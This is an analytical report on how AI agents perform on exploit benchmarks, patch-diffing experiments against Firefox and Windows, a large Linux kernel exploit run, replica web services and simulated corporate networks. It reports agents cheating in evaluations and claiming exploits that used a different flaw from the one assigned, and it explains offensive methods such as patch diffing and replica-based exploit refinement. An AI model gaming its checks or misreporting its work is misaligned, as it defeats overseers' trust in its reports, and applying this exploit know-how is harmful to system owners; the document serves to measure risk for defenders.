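ExploitBench and ExploitGym both include V8 flaws, so their results with defences on should be roughly comparable. Mythos Preview solved 18 of 41 flaws (44%) in ExploitBench and 17 of 185 (9%) in ExploitGym. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in how the tests are designed.

| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Agent receives | Description and patch | Description and triggering input |
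| Attempts per flaw | Three | One |
| Limit | 300 turns | Two hours |
| Defences | On | Off, then on for solved tasks |
| Result | 16 capabilities | Solved or not solved |
| Who decides | A program | A program checks the flag and a model checks the flaw |

The choice of flaws may matter most. ExploitBench takes its flaws from a public tracker of V8 exploits, while many of the V8 flaws in ExploitGym come from a fuzzer. Wang and colleagues point out that crashes found by fuzzers are often harder to exploit. Adding more of these crashes to a benchmark lowers the percentage of flaws an agent exploits, even though the agent is no less dangerous.

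A purely automatic checker gives the same answer every time, but it can be too strict. Lee and Brumley reject exploits that work only occasionally and exploits whose final step runs in a secondary thread. Their test for primitives, as described, uses the vulnerable version of V8, so it would apparently also accept a primitive built from a different flaw in that version. Judging by the ExploitGym transcripts, agents do sometimes switch flaws. A model judge can catch this, but it occasionally makes mistakes.

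Under pass/fail scoring, an agent that escapes the V8 sandbox but fails at the last step gets the same "not solved" result as one that never triggers the flaw, even though a human expert might be able to finish the first agent's exploit. ExploitBench distinguishes the two cases.

Lee and Brumley chose a turn limit because a time limit puts models on slow servers at a disadvantage. They cite an eightfold difference in the number of turns models took in ExploitGym. That figure overstates the difference in speed, because the model with the fewest turns, Opus 4.7, usually stopped long before the deadline. Dividing each model's calls by its running time gives about two calls per minute for GLM-5.1 and five for GPT-5.5, so the real difference in speed was closer to two and a half times, which is still a noticeable handicap for the slower models.

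A turn limit also biases comparisons between models, because a model can think briefly or at length within one turn. For the same 300 turns, a run with Mythos Preview cost over 200 times as much as one with MiniMax M2.7. An attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with the cheaper model, but on these results none would produce an exploit.

Switching the defences off lets more models score above zero, which makes progress visible earlier. But most of the resulting exploits wouldn't work on an up-to-date computer with normal settings. Even with the defences on, both tests use a known version of the program in a prepared environment. Lee and Brumley don't measure whether an exploit would work on a slightly different version or whether security software would detect it.

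### Scores since May 2026

Newer models score far higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, and Help Net Security gives ExploitGym scores for two of the company's specialised security models. In the table, the scores for Claude Fable 5.1 come from a version with fewer safeguards.

| Model | ExploitGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | not given |
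| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 32.1% | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.4% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 78.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 70% |

These scores are not directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 17.5%. Wang and colleagues allowed two hours, whereas OpenAI ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym without even a six-hour limit, though it says the models are fast enough that the limit makes little difference. OpenAI explains in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that it also uses its own version of the test. The announcement describes ExploitBench as harder partly because more defences stay on, so the ExploitGym scores probably come from runs with some defences off, as in the original test.

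GPT-5.5's score can depend heavily on the setup. Wang and colleagues measured 13.4%, while Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports a score of 25.95% from OpenAI. Counting every captured flag would have raised the original result to 23.4%, still below OpenAI's figure.

Some of OpenAI's own scores also conflict. Neowin reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Help Net Security later reported 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, yet OpenAI said in August that GPT-5.6 Cyber had beaten the older model on ExploitGym. OpenAI had introduced a new version of the test by then, which probably explains the contradiction.

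Comparisons within one announcement are safer. With the same time setting, Astra solved 42.4% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 30.3%. If OpenAI used all 898 tasks, Astra solved about 380, compared with the 239 that all the earlier models solved together. Irregular, an outside company that worked with OpenAI, found a larger relative gap on its own tasks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

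The perfect score on ExploitBench means the original 41 flaws can no longer distinguish the strongest models. The score may also partly reflect memorization, since the flaws had long been public. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became known between June and August 2026. On the new set, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%.

These scores are much lower than those on the old set, but memorization isn't the only possible reason. Some of the new flaws may not allow code execution, and an exploit had to work in official releases of Chrome as well as in V8. The 300-turn limit also lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score, which was 11.5% in runs that hit fewer limits. More turns therefore help some models, despite Lee and Brumley's doubts.

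During these tests, Astra again went beyond the flaws it had been given and found and used two zero-days. OpenAI is reporting both to the maintainers.

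## Complete offline runs: from public patch or source code to finished exploit

ExploitGym gives the agent an input that triggers the flaw, which an attacker would normally have to find first. Three larger experiments covered the whole process, from publicly available material to a finished exploit. Anthropic's researchers gave agents security patches for Firefox in one experiment and for Windows in another, and OpenAI's researchers gave agents the Linux kernel's source code in the third. Only the Firefox agents clearly had no internet access.

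### How a patch gives away the flaw

Suppose the photo viewer's developers fix its flaw by adding one line that rejects any picture containing more data than it declares. Anyone who compares the old and new source code, a practice called patch diffing, will see that line and can infer that the old viewer accepts such pictures. They can then build one to attack laptops that still run the old version.

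Real updates are harder to read because they mix security fixes with unrelated changes. If the source code is secret, the attacker has to compare the compiled programs. One tool matches the functions in the old and new versions and lists the ones that changed. A decompiler turns machine code back into something like source code, though most of the original variable names are lost. All of this can happen offline because the operator can download both versions and put them in the workspace.

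Patch comparison used to be slow, specialised work, which gave defenders time to install updates. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 vulnerabilities. It also cites the Citrix Bleed flaw, for which a public exploit appeared about two weeks after the fix in 2023, and the WannaCry attack of 2017, which came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. WannaCry is a poor example, though, because its exploit is widely believed to have come from the US National Security Agency, which would have had it before the patch existed.

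Open-source projects have an additional problem because their fixes are often public before users can install them. Linux developers have traditionally fixed many security flaws quietly, relying on outsiders not to notice the fixes among thousands of other changes. That becomes risky when an agent can cheaply read every change and judge whether it fixes a vulnerability.

### Eighteen Firefox patches

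Xiao and colleagues tested six models on 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had released 15 of them in February 2026 and three in March. Each agent worked in a Linux container with a shell, a text editor and no internet access. The researchers put the following material in the container:

- the published change to the source code, without the test that Mozilla's developers had written for it
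- the name of the affected component and Mozilla's severity rating
- two copies of the JavaScript shell, one from before the fix and one from after, both built with the memory-error detector ASan

Removing the developers' test matters because such a test often contains an input that triggers the flaw. The agents also had no access to Mozilla's security advisory or its private bug report.

The models first had to produce a proof of concept that crashed the old copy but not the new one. Each model had three attempts per flaw, of up to three million tokens each. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on two flaws, Opus 4.8 on 11 and Mythos Preview on 14. Mythos Preview's quickest success took about 12 minutes. It had 13 of the 14 within 40 minutes, and the last one took about three hours.

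To measure reliability, Xiao and colleagues gave each of the three best models 50 attempts at every flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded all 50 times on seven flaws, while Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each did so on only one. An agent that succeeds 50 times out of 50 very probably has a true success rate above 94% on that flaw, so an attacker with Mythos Preview would rarely need a second attempt on those seven.

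In the next stage, the agents started from a successful proof of concept and had three attempts to turn it into an exploit. The checker hid a random secret in a file that JavaScript can't normally read. An exploit counted only if it returned the secret on the old version and failed on the new one. Mythos Preview exploited eight of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 exploited two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exploited one each. The remaining models exploited none.

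Mythos Preview's first exploit took just under an hour, including the time for the proof of concept, and all eight took roughly 12 hours. These times come from the fastest attempt at each flaw, measured from that attempt's own start, so getting eight exploits in 12 hours would require running all the attempts in parallel. One agent working through the patches in sequence would take considerably longer.

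The target was the JavaScript engine on its own, as in the earlier Firefox experiment, so an attacker would still have to get past the browser's other defences. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview has done this at least once, combining four vulnerabilities in a web browser exploit that escaped both the browser's and the operating system's sandboxes. One success doesn't show how many of the eight Firefox exploits could be extended in the same way.

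The choice of flaws may also have favoured Claude models. Fifteen of the 18 patches come from Firefox 148, the version in which Mozilla also fixed the flaws Opus 4.6 had found. Xiao and colleagues don't say whether the two sets overlap. If they overlap, the test included flaws that a Claude model had already found.

The sample is also small. Even if the 18 flaws had been chosen at random, eight successes would be consistent with a true success rate between about 25% and 66%.

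### Twenty-one Windows patches without source code

Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, so the second experiment tested whether agents could work from compiled programs. Xiao and colleagues chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel that became public in January and February 2026, after the training data of all the tested models ended. All 21 allow privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account on the computer gains more control than the account permits. An account called SYSTEM has the highest level of control on Windows.

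The agents received what an attacker could have obtained on the day of the patch:

- the compiled files from before and after the fix
- Microsoft's public list of function names and their addresses
- a decompiled copy of the vulnerable file and a list of the functions that had changed
- Microsoft's advisory, which gives the type and severity of the flaw

They also had a virtual machine running the vulnerable version of Windows, set up to crash immediately when a memory error occurred. Scripts compiled the agent's code, copied it to this machine, ran it under an ordinary account and reported any crash.

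The code had no network access on the test machine. Xiao and colleagues don't say whether the workspace where the agent wrote it had network access, so the evidence for isolation is slightly weaker than in the Firefox experiment. But every file on the list can be downloaded in advance, and no step they describe requires the internet.

Mythos Preview used 18 of the 21 flaws to crash Windows, the first after 31 minutes and all of them within six hours, for about $2,200. Opus 4.8 did so with 15, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 with 13 each. The gap between models was much larger for finished exploits. Mythos Preview gained full control through eight flaws, for $15,700, and no other model gained full control through any. In several attempts, Opus 4.8 could read and write kernel memory freely and had found a leak that defeated address randomisation, but it never combined these primitives into an exploit.

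The harness recompiled each submission, ran it on a fresh virtual machine, and checked which account the program was using before and after the exploit ran. A random code prevented the agent from printing the expected answer. A second model then checked the transcript and code for cheating, such as replacing the command that reports the account name, and checked that the exploit used the assigned flaw.

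Microsoft had predicted that attackers were unlikely or less likely to exploit 14 of the 21 flaws. Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of those 14, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's ratings may need to change. The 13 crashes are weak evidence for this, because the ratings predict exploitation, which takes more than a crash. Mythos Preview provided better evidence by gaining full control through one flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely", the lowest category.

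Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person without specialised knowledge could now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. That goes further than their results. Mythos Preview failed to exploit 13 of the 21 Windows flaws, the successes cost $15,700, and the eight Firefox exploits took 12 hours. People with specialised knowledge had built the harness, prepared the test machine and written the checks. A novice might not need to know how a kernel exploit works if someone else supplied a good harness.

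### The exploit's speed and the patch gap

Even with these reservations, the exploits were ready long before most users could have been protected. For the Firefox patches, the median time between the fix appearing in Mozilla's public source code and the release of a version containing it was 19 days. Twelve hours is less than 3% of that. The fix behind Mythos Preview's fastest exploit had been public for 18 days before Firefox 148 came out. (This comparison is hypothetical, because the researchers used only fixes that had been public for at least 90 days.)

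Firefox is also a favourable case for defenders because it downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart to install them. For Windows, Xiao and colleagues use the schedule of Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that distributes updates to companies' computers in stages. The service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of those computers and doesn't force a restart until day 11. Industrial equipment and medical devices can take much longer to update because their operators can't easily interrupt them or have to wait for the manufacturer.

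A simple example shows how much the attacker's speed matters. Suppose a company has 1,000 laptops with the flawed photo viewer, and equal numbers of them install the fix each day until all are safe after ten days. Counting one exposed laptop for one day as one laptop-day, the total exposure after an exploit becomes available is

1,000 × (10 − *t*)² / 20,

where *t* is the number of days the attacker needs to build it.

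| Exploit ready after | All laptops updated after | Exposure in laptop-days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10 days | 0 |
| 8 days | 10 days | 200 |
| 12 hours | 10 days | 4,513 |
| 1 hour | 10 days | 4,958 |
| 12 hours | 5 days | 2,025 |

Going from eight days to 12 hours multiplies the exposure by more than 22. Going from 12 hours to one hour adds only about 10%. Models that are already this fast therefore gain little from further speed, though they could still become more dangerous by exploiting a larger share of flaws. Defenders gain much more from speeding up, since updating all the laptops in five days instead of ten cuts the exposure by more than half. (The last row uses the same formula with the five-day schedule.)

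Mozilla has already switched from monthly to roughly weekly releases of its small Firefox updates. Xiao and colleagues think a more durable solution would be to reduce the number of exploitable bugs, for example by rewriting important components in languages that prevent memory errors.

An attacker with a finished exploit still has to find vulnerable computers, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The exposure in the table is an opportunity for attackers, but many of the laptops might never be attacked.

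### The Linux kernel run

OpenAI's researchers started without patches. Their *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a system of agents that finds flaws in the Linux kernel, tests whether they are exploitable and writes fixes for them. The run took place in mid-October 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber. The goal of each exploit was to get from an ordinary account to root, the Linux account with full control.

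The Linux kernel has more than 40 million lines of code. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, one group of agents selected the security-relevant parts that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the total. A second group searched those parts for flaws, and a third tried to trigger each suspected flaw in a virtual machine. Other agents then wrote exploits against an ordinary desktop version of Linux with its standard protections on.

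| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Select code to examine | 5,034 targets, about 2.8 million lines |
| Search for flaws | 2,308 leads in 12 hours |
| Trigger them | 1,724 reproduced in 30 hours |
| Judge what they allow | 1,238 could give root access, 313 could leak information |
| Write exploits | 1,169 gave root access, 291 leaked information |
| Group exploits of the same flaw | 948 distinct flaws that gave root access |

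The agents wrote an exploit for about 94% of the flaws they had judged capable of giving root access. The counts of targets and lines come from ENTER.CO's Spanish article *OpenAI*, and the breakdown into 1,238 and 313 comes from Punto Informatico's Italian article *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI*.

That share is high compared with ExploitGym, where Mythos Preview solved 12 of 193 kernel tasks. A newer model probably explains part of the difference. But ExploitGym's tasks also include flaws that may be impossible to exploit, while OpenAI's agents had already discarded unpromising ones.

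The agents failed to reproduce 584 leads. Punto Informatico calls these false positives, but TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* attributes just 3% of them to mistaken analysis by the model. If TechRadar is right, many of the others may be real flaws that the agents couldn't trigger in their test environment.

### Whether the Linux run was offline

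Help Net Security writes that the agents reproduced flaws in "isolated virtual machines", and The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) also describes a closed-off environment. Neither mentions internet access, so it is unclear whether the run was offline. The virtual machines may have been isolated only from each other and from their host computers.

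International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. Internet access could have affected the results for the other 360, because an agent that could search the web might have read about some of them, but it would not explain the discovery of the 588.

The work itself doesn't seem to require a network, because the kernel's source code, a compiler and a virtual machine all fit in an isolated workspace, and the agent can check for root access locally. So an offline run on this scale is plausible, but the October run doesn't prove it. That run also depended on a model running on OpenAI's servers, as the Anthropic experiments depended on Anthropic's.

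### Exploits that used the wrong flaw

In an earlier run of the same system, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits. Human reviewers found that 20 of these exploits gained root access through a different zero-day from the one assigned. OpenAI then tightened the instructions and added an independent check that each exploit uses the assigned flaw.

As in ExploitGym, switching to a different flaw makes no difference to an attacker, but it can mislead a defender. Suppose an agent reports that a picture-size flaw in the photo viewer gives full control, but its exploit uses a flaw in the thumbnail code. If the developers fix the size check, the exploit will still work on the updated laptops.

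The mistake can also distort the count of exploitable flaws, because two exploits assigned to different flaws may both use a third. Grouping them by assignment would then count two flaws when the agents had exploited only one. At the earlier run's error rate, about 117 of October's 1,169 root exploits would have used the wrong flaw. The new check should have reduced this number, and security researchers also review every exploit before OpenAI reports it to the kernel's maintainers. Removing duplicates accounts for most or all of the drop from 1,169 to 948, but TechRadar writes that OpenAI also removed false positives at this step.

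### What a finished exploit costs

The October run cost $1,213,430 at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $1,280 per exploitable flaw. An earlier run in July with GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 root exploits for $513,690, according to ENTER.CO. OpenAI also tested the system for 112 hours on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays for exploits against a hardened Linux kernel.

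| Run | Root or SYSTEM exploits | Model fees | Fees per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows patches, Mythos Preview | 8 | $15,700 | $1,960 |
| Linux, July, GPT-5.6 Sol | 166 | $513,690 | $3,090 |
| Linux, October, GPT-6 Cyber | 948 | $1,213,430 | $1,280 |
| Hardened Linux kernel, OpenAI's system | 21 | $32,936 | $1,570 |

Xiao and colleagues give no dollar figure for the Firefox exploits.

The costs per exploit are close, considering how different the tasks were. The October figure includes searching for the flaws and writing patches, which the Windows agents didn't have to do. An attacker who didn't need patches could spend less, but none of the figures includes the salaries of the people who built the harnesses and reviewed the results.

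These averages also describe large runs, not the price of exploiting a particular flaw. An attacker who needs to exploit one specific Windows flaw might pay for many attempts and get nothing, since Mythos Preview failed on 13 of the 21.

Each exploit cost only about a quarter more on the hardened kernel than on the ordinary one, but the hardened-kernel run was much smaller, so this isn't good evidence that hardening makes little difference. An agent may find the easiest flaws first, and the cost per exploit could rise quickly as those run out.

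Crashes are still far cheaper to produce than exploits. The 18 Windows proofs of concept cost about $120 each, roughly a sixteenth of the price of a full exploit. SEC-bench's *OpenAI Codex (v0.115.0) + GPT-5.4 (xhigh)*, a page of benchmark results, lists individual V8 flaws that GPT-5.4 triggered at an apparent cost of about $1 to $14 each. These were memory errors and V8 sandbox violations, so an attacker would have more work to do.

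OpenAI compares its costs with the $20,000 and $70,000 that two hacking competitions have paid for a Linux root exploit. At those prices, it values the October results at $18.9 million to $66.3 million. Competitions pay these prices because such exploits have been rare. No buyer is likely to pay the same for each of 948, so the comparison is a better measure of what expert work used to cost than of what the exploits are worth now.

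### What outsiders have been able to confirm

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the targets, ran the agents and reported the results themselves. Both companies sell access to their models, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers the day after it published the Linux results. TechRadar wrote that the Linux report read partly like "guerilla marketing" for the new model. International Business Times Australia notes that independent verification of OpenAI's claims has been limited.

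The results also show what the models can do for someone with access that ordinary customers don't have. Xiao and colleagues switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, and OpenAI used a model it hadn't yet released. With the normal filters on, the models might achieve much less, as GPT-5.5 did in ExploitGym.

Maintainers' patches are some of the best outside evidence, because maintainers examine the code and have no reason to fix flaws that don't exist. Ten days after the Linux run began, they had merged patches for 61 of the root-access flaws into the main kernel, and 43 more patches were waiting to be merged. People were publicly reporting and discussing another 299. Some of those patches were probably responses to other people's reports, which would make them stronger evidence that the flaws are real, since someone else had found them too. A patch shows that the maintainers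 agreed there was something to fix, but it doesn't confirm that OpenAI's exploit gives root access, and OpenAI has kept the technical details secret.

The maintainers are certainly receiving more reports. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities fixed in each Linux kernel release rose from roughly 500 to nearly 2,000. These figures were public before OpenAI's run, so the run can't have caused the increase. Other models also contributed, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in several open-source projects. Linux creator Linus Torvalds said in November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true".

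To avoid overwhelming maintainers, OpenAI sends reports through a programme it runs with Trail of Bits. Security engineers review the findings first, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). This makes the reports more useful, but it also means that maintainers react only to the filtered findings, not to everything the agents produce.

Outside benchmarks can confirm that a model can build a working exploit, which maintainers' patches can't. Mythos Preview built working exploits on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym. But Anthropic ran the model's trials for ExploitGym, and apparently for ExploitBench as well, so these results weren't fully independent. Both benchmarks also used known flaws, so they can't confirm OpenAI's claim to have found hundreds of new ones.

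The Indian Express cites figures from Google's threat analysts, who counted 5,045 disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. ITPro reports that the number of vulnerabilities attackers exploit has risen similarly, and that researchers at the security company Forescout had warned in April of an explosion in vulnerabilities. The rise fits that forecast, but it doesn't show how many of the flaws language models found, or whether any agent could have exploited them offline.

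Google's kernelCTF would be a more direct test of the exploits, since Google decides which ones to accept. Google had accepted 26 zero-day root exploits from all participants in 2026, while OpenAI's system produced 21 in under five days. OpenAI estimates that Google would pay about $1.5 million for these 21 if it accepted them, but OpenAI developed them on its own adapted version of the test.

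## Replica services and the step to a live target

The Firefox, Windows and Linux agents attacked software that ran in their own workspace or on a test machine beside it. Stealing private albums from a photo-sharing website requires attacking a program on the company's server, which an agent in an isolated workspace can't reach. The operator can instead give the agent a replica service, a local copy of the website, to attack.

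### How a replica works

The arrangement resembles the web tasks in Cybench. The operator installs the same version of the website's software in a second container, often with its database in a third. A private network with no route to the internet connects them to the agent's container. The operator also hides a flag where visitors should not be able to read it, such as in the database.

A failed attack can crash the website or alter its data, so the agent needs a way to start again. In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues let the agent ask a separate control server to return the target to a clean state. Resetting also keeps one agent's work from helping the next. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on another model's progress against the same system.

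### CVE-Bench

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) provides replicas for 40 known flaws in free, open-source web applications, including online shops, mail servers and tools for running AI models. A CVE number identifies a flaw in the public catalogue. All 40 flaws became public over a period of about six weeks in 2024 and scored at least 9 on the standard ten-point severity scale.

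One flaw is in a WordPress add-on for online courses, which doesn't check whether a visitor has permission to change or delete data. Its replica has one container for the website and another for the database. The researchers ran their own exploit from a separate, connected container to confirm that the flaw was there. Setting up a replica and reproducing its exploit typically took 5 to 24 hours of work, so the whole set would have taken roughly 200 to 960 hours.

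The agent can succeed by achieving any of eight goals:

- making the website unavailable
- reading a protected file
- creating a file on the server
- reading a secret database table
- changing the database
- logging in as the administrator
- giving an ordinary account more privileges
- making the server contact a forbidden address

A grading program in the website's container checks the result. For example, it requests the home page to see whether the site still responds, and calculates a checksum of a database table to see whether its contents have changed. The administrator's password is random, so the agent can't guess it, and the rules forbid attacking the grader.

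In 2025, the best agents on CVE-Bench succeeded on 12.5% of the tasks within five attempts when they had a description of the flaw and on 10% when they didn't, a difference of one task. Descriptions helped much more in an earlier experiment cited in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), where GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known flaws with descriptions and 7% without. The CVE-Bench agents probably succeeded too rarely for a description to help much.

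*CyberEvolver* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had reached 90% on the original version of the test by February 2026. Some of those successes may not be valid, because a later audit found problems with how that version judged attacks. Version 2.0 corrected those problems. Version 2.1.0 stopped counting uploading an arbitrary file as a success and required the agent to run code on the server instead.

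### Building replicas automatically

Language models can also help build a replica. *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino, 2025) describes a system in which a model reads a flaw's catalogue entry and the web pages it links to, then works out which software version is needed to reproduce the flaw and what should happen after a successful attack, such as a crash. The model writes an exploit and the instructions for building the containers, runs both, and uses the error messages to correct them.

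The model also decides how many containers the replica needs. One flaw was in a program that downloads data from web servers, so the model built one container for the program and another for a server the program could contact. The finished replica can run offline, although the model needs the linked pages to design it.

The system reproduced 71 of 102 flaws, or about 70%, sometimes with human help. The true rate may be much lower, because the 102 flaws are very probably the collection in which Chen's audit found many unreliable signs of success.

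Routers and cameras are much harder to copy because their software depends on particular hardware. He and colleagues tested 150 combinations of model and flaw. An agent got the device's own software running properly in only 11, and in eight of those it also triggered the flaw. Building the replica was therefore the main obstacle, though the devices that are easiest to copy may also have the flaws that are easiest to trigger. The most successful model, GLM-5.2, did well largely because it was better at finding and downloading the right software, which an agent without internet access can't do.

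The software behind a company's website may be public, but the company's settings, passwords and custom code usually aren't. An operator who wants to attack the site has to guess them to build a replica, and the replica will differ from the real site wherever a guess is wrong.

### How a live system differs

The table shows how likely an exploit is to survive each difference between the replica and the live system.

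| Property | Does an exploit tested offline tend to work? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | Not if the live system has the fix; often uncertain for other versions | Tests on old and fixed copies |
| Configuration | Often not, if the replica has different settings | Expert review of real projects |
| Active defences | Less often | Tests with defences on and off |
| Memory layout | Yes, if the exploit finds the addresses on each run | Tests on local copies |
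| Timing | Usually, unless the flaw depends on precise timing | Mostly reasoning |
| Monitoring | It may work, but the defender may soon remove the attacker | Simulated networks with defenders |
| Number of tries | Only if it is reliable enough for the tries available | Probability calculation |

A system that uses a vulnerable version of a component isn't always vulnerable itself. *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) collected 75 cases in which a software project used a component with a known flaw. Security experts judged that the flaw affected the project in only 22 of them (29.3%). In 38 others, the project never ran the flawed part of the component. The remaining 15 were safe for other reasons, including their configuration or the environment they ran in.

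So an attacker who finds the right version number on a live server may still have nothing to exploit. The 29.3% isn't an estimate for servers in general, because the cases came from popular open-source projects and the experts judged them without attempting attacks. The flaws were also in components, and a flaw in the website's main program is probably easier to reach.

Some flaws affect many versions of the same software. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on current, off-the-shelf software and devices without planting any flaws. The model found a memory error in a widely used database and wrote an exploit that ran commands on the server. The error was present in several of the database's release lines, including the newest. Astra also ran its own code in the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but the testers had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which a real attack would have to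 escape.

Irregular reports that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit new flaws in "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. Both statements can be true, because a system can be well protected without having every available defence. Irregular worked with OpenAI on its tests, so neither source is fully independent.

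Memory layout is one of the easier differences to prepare for, because it also changes whenever the replica restarts. An exploit that finds the addresses it needs after every restart has a good chance of finding them on a live server with the same program and settings.

Timing is harder to reproduce. A replica in the next container responds almost immediately and has no other visitors, whereas a live website may be far away and serve thousands of people at once. This difference matters a lot if an exploit has to make two events happen in a particular order or measure tiny delays. It has little effect on a flaw that opens a private album when someone changes a number in the page's address. The operator can add delays and traffic to the replica, but may not know how much the real server has.

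### When a 30% success rate is enough

An exploit that fails most of the time can be adequate if the server program restarts by itself after a crash and nobody investigates. Suppose an exploit against the photo-sharing website works in 30% of tries and crashes the program in the rest, and the program restarts within ten seconds. The attacker then needs about 3.3 tries (1/0.3) on average. The chance of at least one success in ten tries is 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰), and ten tries take less than two minutes.

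If the first failure raises an alarm and the company disconnects the server, the same exploit has only a 30% chance of ever working. Most companies probably fall somewhere in between. If each failure has a probability *a* of ending the attack, the chance of succeeding before that happens is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*a*).

| Chance that a failure ends the attack | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
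| 1% | 98% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% |

Monitoring that catches only one failure in ten therefore doesn't protect the website very well against this exploit. It would protect it much better against an exploit that succeeds on 1% of attempts, which would have about a 9% chance of succeeding before someone noticed.

An agent can run the exploit against the replica hundreds of times, find out why it fails, and perhaps raise its success rate from 30% to 90% before anyone tries it on the live website. This works only for causes of failure that the replica shares with the live website. If the exploit fails because the company uses a setting that differs from the replica's, it will fail every time, and the formula no longer applies.

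An attacker who doesn't care which company gets hacked can accept a lower success rate. At a 30% success rate, one try against each of 1,000 similar websites would produce about 300 successes, even if every failure raised an alarm, unless the companies warned each other in time.

### A simulated corporate network

A replica of one website tests one break-in, but attackers often want data from a machine that isn't directly connected to the internet. To reach it, they have to take over several machines in turn. Evaluators test this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of vulnerable computers.

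AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company with about 20 machines in four separate parts of a network. The agent starts with a connection to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The steps include exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing passwords and moving between machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, which cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

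In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a later version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5. A joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) added more results in July.

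| Model | Report | Complete runs | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | not given |
| GLM-5.2 | July | not given | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable US models | July | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

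Ten runs are too few to measure small improvements. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of at least three successes would appear about a quarter of the time. The improvement is easier to believe because the newer checkpoint also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten runs. No model had completed that range before. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computer part of it, so its ability with industrial equipment wasn't tested.

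Small differences in reliability also matter more in a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, a model that completed each step 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of runs, and one that completed each step 98.4% of the time would finish 60%. Real steps vary a lot in difficulty, so these figures only illustrate how a modest improvement can double the number of complete attacks.

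AISI says its ranges are easier than real networks because they have no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The joint assessment adds that The Last Ones contains an intentional attack path, so the agent always has a way through. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can autonomously attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but AISI can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

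Cheating could also affect the scores. AISI wrote in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, though that doesn't show how many of the completed runs involved cheating.

### Adding defenders

AISI and RAND both want tests with active defenders. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) built such tests by adding a second agent that strengthens the simulated network, watches for intruders and responds while the first agent attacks. The attacking agent achieved between 41% and 100% of its goals without a defender, depending on the network, and between 0% and 55% with one.

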